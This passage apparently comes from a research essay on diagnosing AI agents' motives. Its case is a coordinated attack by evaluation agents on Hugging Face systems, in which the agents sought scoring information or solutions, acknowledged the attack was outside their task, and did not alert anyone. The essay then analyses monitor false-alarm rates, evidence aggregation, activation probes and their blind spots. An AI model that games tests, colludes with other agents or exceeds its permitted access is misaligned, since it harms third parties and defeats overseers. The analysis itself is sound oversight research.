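The July records contain two accidental versions of the test. In one, many agents could already produce their flag and joined the attack anyway, so getting the flag was not their reason. In the other, an agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs that the agents had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

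A deliberate test would re-run the evaluation with a mock version of Hugging Face. Giving the agents the real scoring code at the start, to see whether they still attack, probably wouldn't reveal their intentions. The code would show them that the flag they already had was enough, so they would probably submit it and stop, regardless of what they had hoped to find. Giving them a solution has the same problem, because an agent that can pass honestly doesn't need to understand the scoring.

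These re-runs would still show whether the agents attacked to pass the test. If they attacked even when a pass was assured, they had another reason, such as helping other agents or exploring for its own sake.

To separate the two motives, one could instead change what the agents would gain from the attack. This follows Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's wording, since an action also makes no difference to an outcome that it can't bring about. The agents would receive reliable information about what the mock site contains:

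| What the site contains | If agents want scoring information | If agents want solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Attack | Attack |
| Scoring information only | Attack | No attack |
| Solutions only | No attack | Attack |
| Neither | No attack | No attack |

The tasks would have to be solvable, or the agents might ignore solutions because they believed none could work. An attack on a site with neither would again suggest some other motive.

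Each re-run would need a new message board and a new group of agents. Agents on the same board influence one another, so 700 agents joining one attack is closer to one observation than to 700. Suppose researchers ran five boards with only scoring information and five with only solutions, and agents attacked on all five scoring boards but on none of the solution boards. If the contents made no difference, the chance that five attacks among ten boards would all occur on the scoring boards would be 1 in 252. Replaying a single agent from just before it joined the attack, as in the refund case, would take fewer resources and could show which messages persuaded it.

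However, nobody can currently run these tests on the main model. METR could not query it, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but its motives may have been different.

Even a clear result would not mean that the agents were harmless. The damage to Hugging Face resembles the damage to Alice's car, because the agents would presumably have attacked even if the same damage had been certain anyway. They therefore did not intend it in Ward and colleagues' sense, which corresponds to what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the limits of their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the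 same. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. An agent that knowingly does harm while pursuing something else may be as serious a problem for oversight as one that aims at harm.

### Adding up weak evidence

When re-runs are impossible, an investigator may have to combine many steps that are each only slightly suspicious. One way is to check every step with an alarm. Suppose the alarm wrongly goes off on 1% of innocent steps and its errors are independent. For an innocent run of 200 steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is

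1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

So 87% of innocent runs would set off the alarm. To reduce this to 1%, the alarm could go off on only about one innocent step in 20,000, and an alarm that strict would probably miss most weak signs.

The errors may not be independent. As few as 1% of innocent runs would set off the alarm if the errors all fell in the same few unusual runs, but every innocent run would if they were spread evenly. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms on whole runs, because the error rate for single steps doesn't determine how many runs will set off the alarm.

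Another way is to add up the evidence before deciding. Suppose that each of 30 steps is 1.2 times as likely if the agent has a hidden aim as it would be otherwise. No single step would convince anyone, but if they are independent, the ratios multiply:

1.2^30 ≈ 237

If the starting odds were even, the evidence would put the odds of a hidden aim at about 237 to 1. But if only one run in 1,000 involves a hidden aim, the same evidence raises the probability to about 19%.

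Steps in a closed loop are not independent, because each one depends on what the agent has already done. The correct calculation uses the whole history at every step:

new odds = old odds × the product over t of [π_aim(a_t | h_t) / π_none(a_t | h_t)]

Here π_aim is the policy of an agent with the hidden aim and π_none is that of an agent without it. The probabilities of the observations cancel because the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not its aim. The formula holds even if the steps aren't independent, but the ratio of 1.2 must still hold given everything before the step.

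Steps in a long record are often not independent evidence of an agent's intentions. Once an agent has joined an attack, its next 29 steps may be much the same whether it has a hidden aim or is just following the group. Only the decision to join then counts as evidence, and the odds are 1.2 to 1, compared with 237 to 1 if all 30 steps were independent. If the 30 steps reflect five separate decisions, the odds are 1.2^5, or about 2.5 to 1.

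History can also make a step stronger evidence of an agent's aim. If an agent continues an attack after learning that it can already pass the test, that step may be stronger evidence than all the earlier ones. In practice, the hard part is estimating π_none, which means working out what an agent without the aim would have done in the same unusual situation.

The same problem affects evidence from many agents. Of the 100 agents in METR's analysis, 97 mentioned the scoring, but they had been reading the same message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined the attack, most of them within hours. If one influential message had presented the attack as a way to learn about the scoring, dozens of agents might have repeated that reason. One model tagged all the transcripts, so if it consistently misread a phrase, it could also have made the same error many times.

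### Following internal signals through a run

A model's activations might provide evidence that is missing from its text, but readings from them also need to be combined over time. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) combined such readings for models that reason in writing before they answer. They applied a probe at every token to predict whether the final answer would be harmful, and called the sequence of predictions a probe trajectory. A trajectory covers one response rather than a series of actions, but combining its readings is difficult in much the same way.

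Readings based on one token at a time were very unsteady, moving by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore kept the highest value so far of each number that the probe computes:

z_t = the maximum of z_1, z_2, …, z_t, taken separately for each number

A final calculation turns these maximum values into a probability, which can still rise or fall. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, this method had an average AUC of 0.925 on one set of test prompts. Averaging the values instead gave 0.913, and using only the last token gave 0.720. Language models that read the written reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

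Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the whole trajectory, including its trend and fluctuations. This added an average of 21.7 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, where the original probe did worst. With one Gemma model, for example, the AUC on a different set of prompts rose from 0.307 to 0.802. Part of such a gain is easy to get, because 0.307 is worse than guessing and reversing the probe's predictions would give 0.693.

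The method was less useful when the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, which is where an overseer would need it most. This happened in 3% to 12% of cases. The original probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these at a false-positive rate of 5%, and neither was clearly better. Keeping the highest values may also bring back the problem with alarms, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high value. Anyone using this method on agents should set the threshold from innocent runs of similar length.

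Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, labelled steps in actual agent runs as succeeding or failing. For each step, they had the agent finish the task several times from that point and averaged its final rewards. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with known ones, to decide which averages were high or low enough to label.

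Suppose they have 99 known failing steps and 99 known successful ones, and a new step has an average reward of 0.8. The labelling would work like this:

1. Four of the failing steps scored 0.8 or more, so the p-value for failure is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.
2. Of the successful steps, 59 scored 0.8 or less, so the p-value for success is (59 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.60.
3. The threshold for both is 0.1. The new step is unusual for a failing step but not for a successful one, so its label is "success".

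A step that fits both groups, or neither, gets no label. The method limits the chance of labelling a successful step as failing, or a failing step as successful, to 10%. This guarantee assumes that the known steps and the new one are independent and come from the same source. But steps within a run are not independent, and steering the agent changes the source of later steps. The limit also applies to each step separately, so the chance of an error somewhere in a run can be higher. If errors were independent and occurred at the full 10% rate, about 65% of ten-step runs would contain at least one wrong label.

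Kaur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a small and fairly old model. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the probes were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 50% to 100% on new ones, depending on the step and layer. In ALFWorld they were right 60% to 95% of the time. All the ALFWorld percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 test cases per step. With so few cases, the lowest scores would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The 10% limit applies to the labels, not to the probes' own mistakes.

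Steering the agent once, at its third step, improved its accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three methods that use more resources. The probes may therefore be more useful for warnings than for corrections. They also measure success at the assigned task, not intention. An agent with a second aim that didn't interfere with its task could get the same labels as an agent without one.

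METR's evidence about the July attack came from text, not activations. If OpenAI restored the main model, it could run the saved transcripts through the model and read the activations at the point where each agent joined the attack. A probe on those activations might indicate that an agent was looking for information about the scoring. But the transcripts mention the scoring constantly, so a probe could seem accurate just by detecting the topic. Researchers could check this by applying the probe in the re-runs with the mock site and seeing whether it predicts which agents stop attacking when the site has no scoring information.
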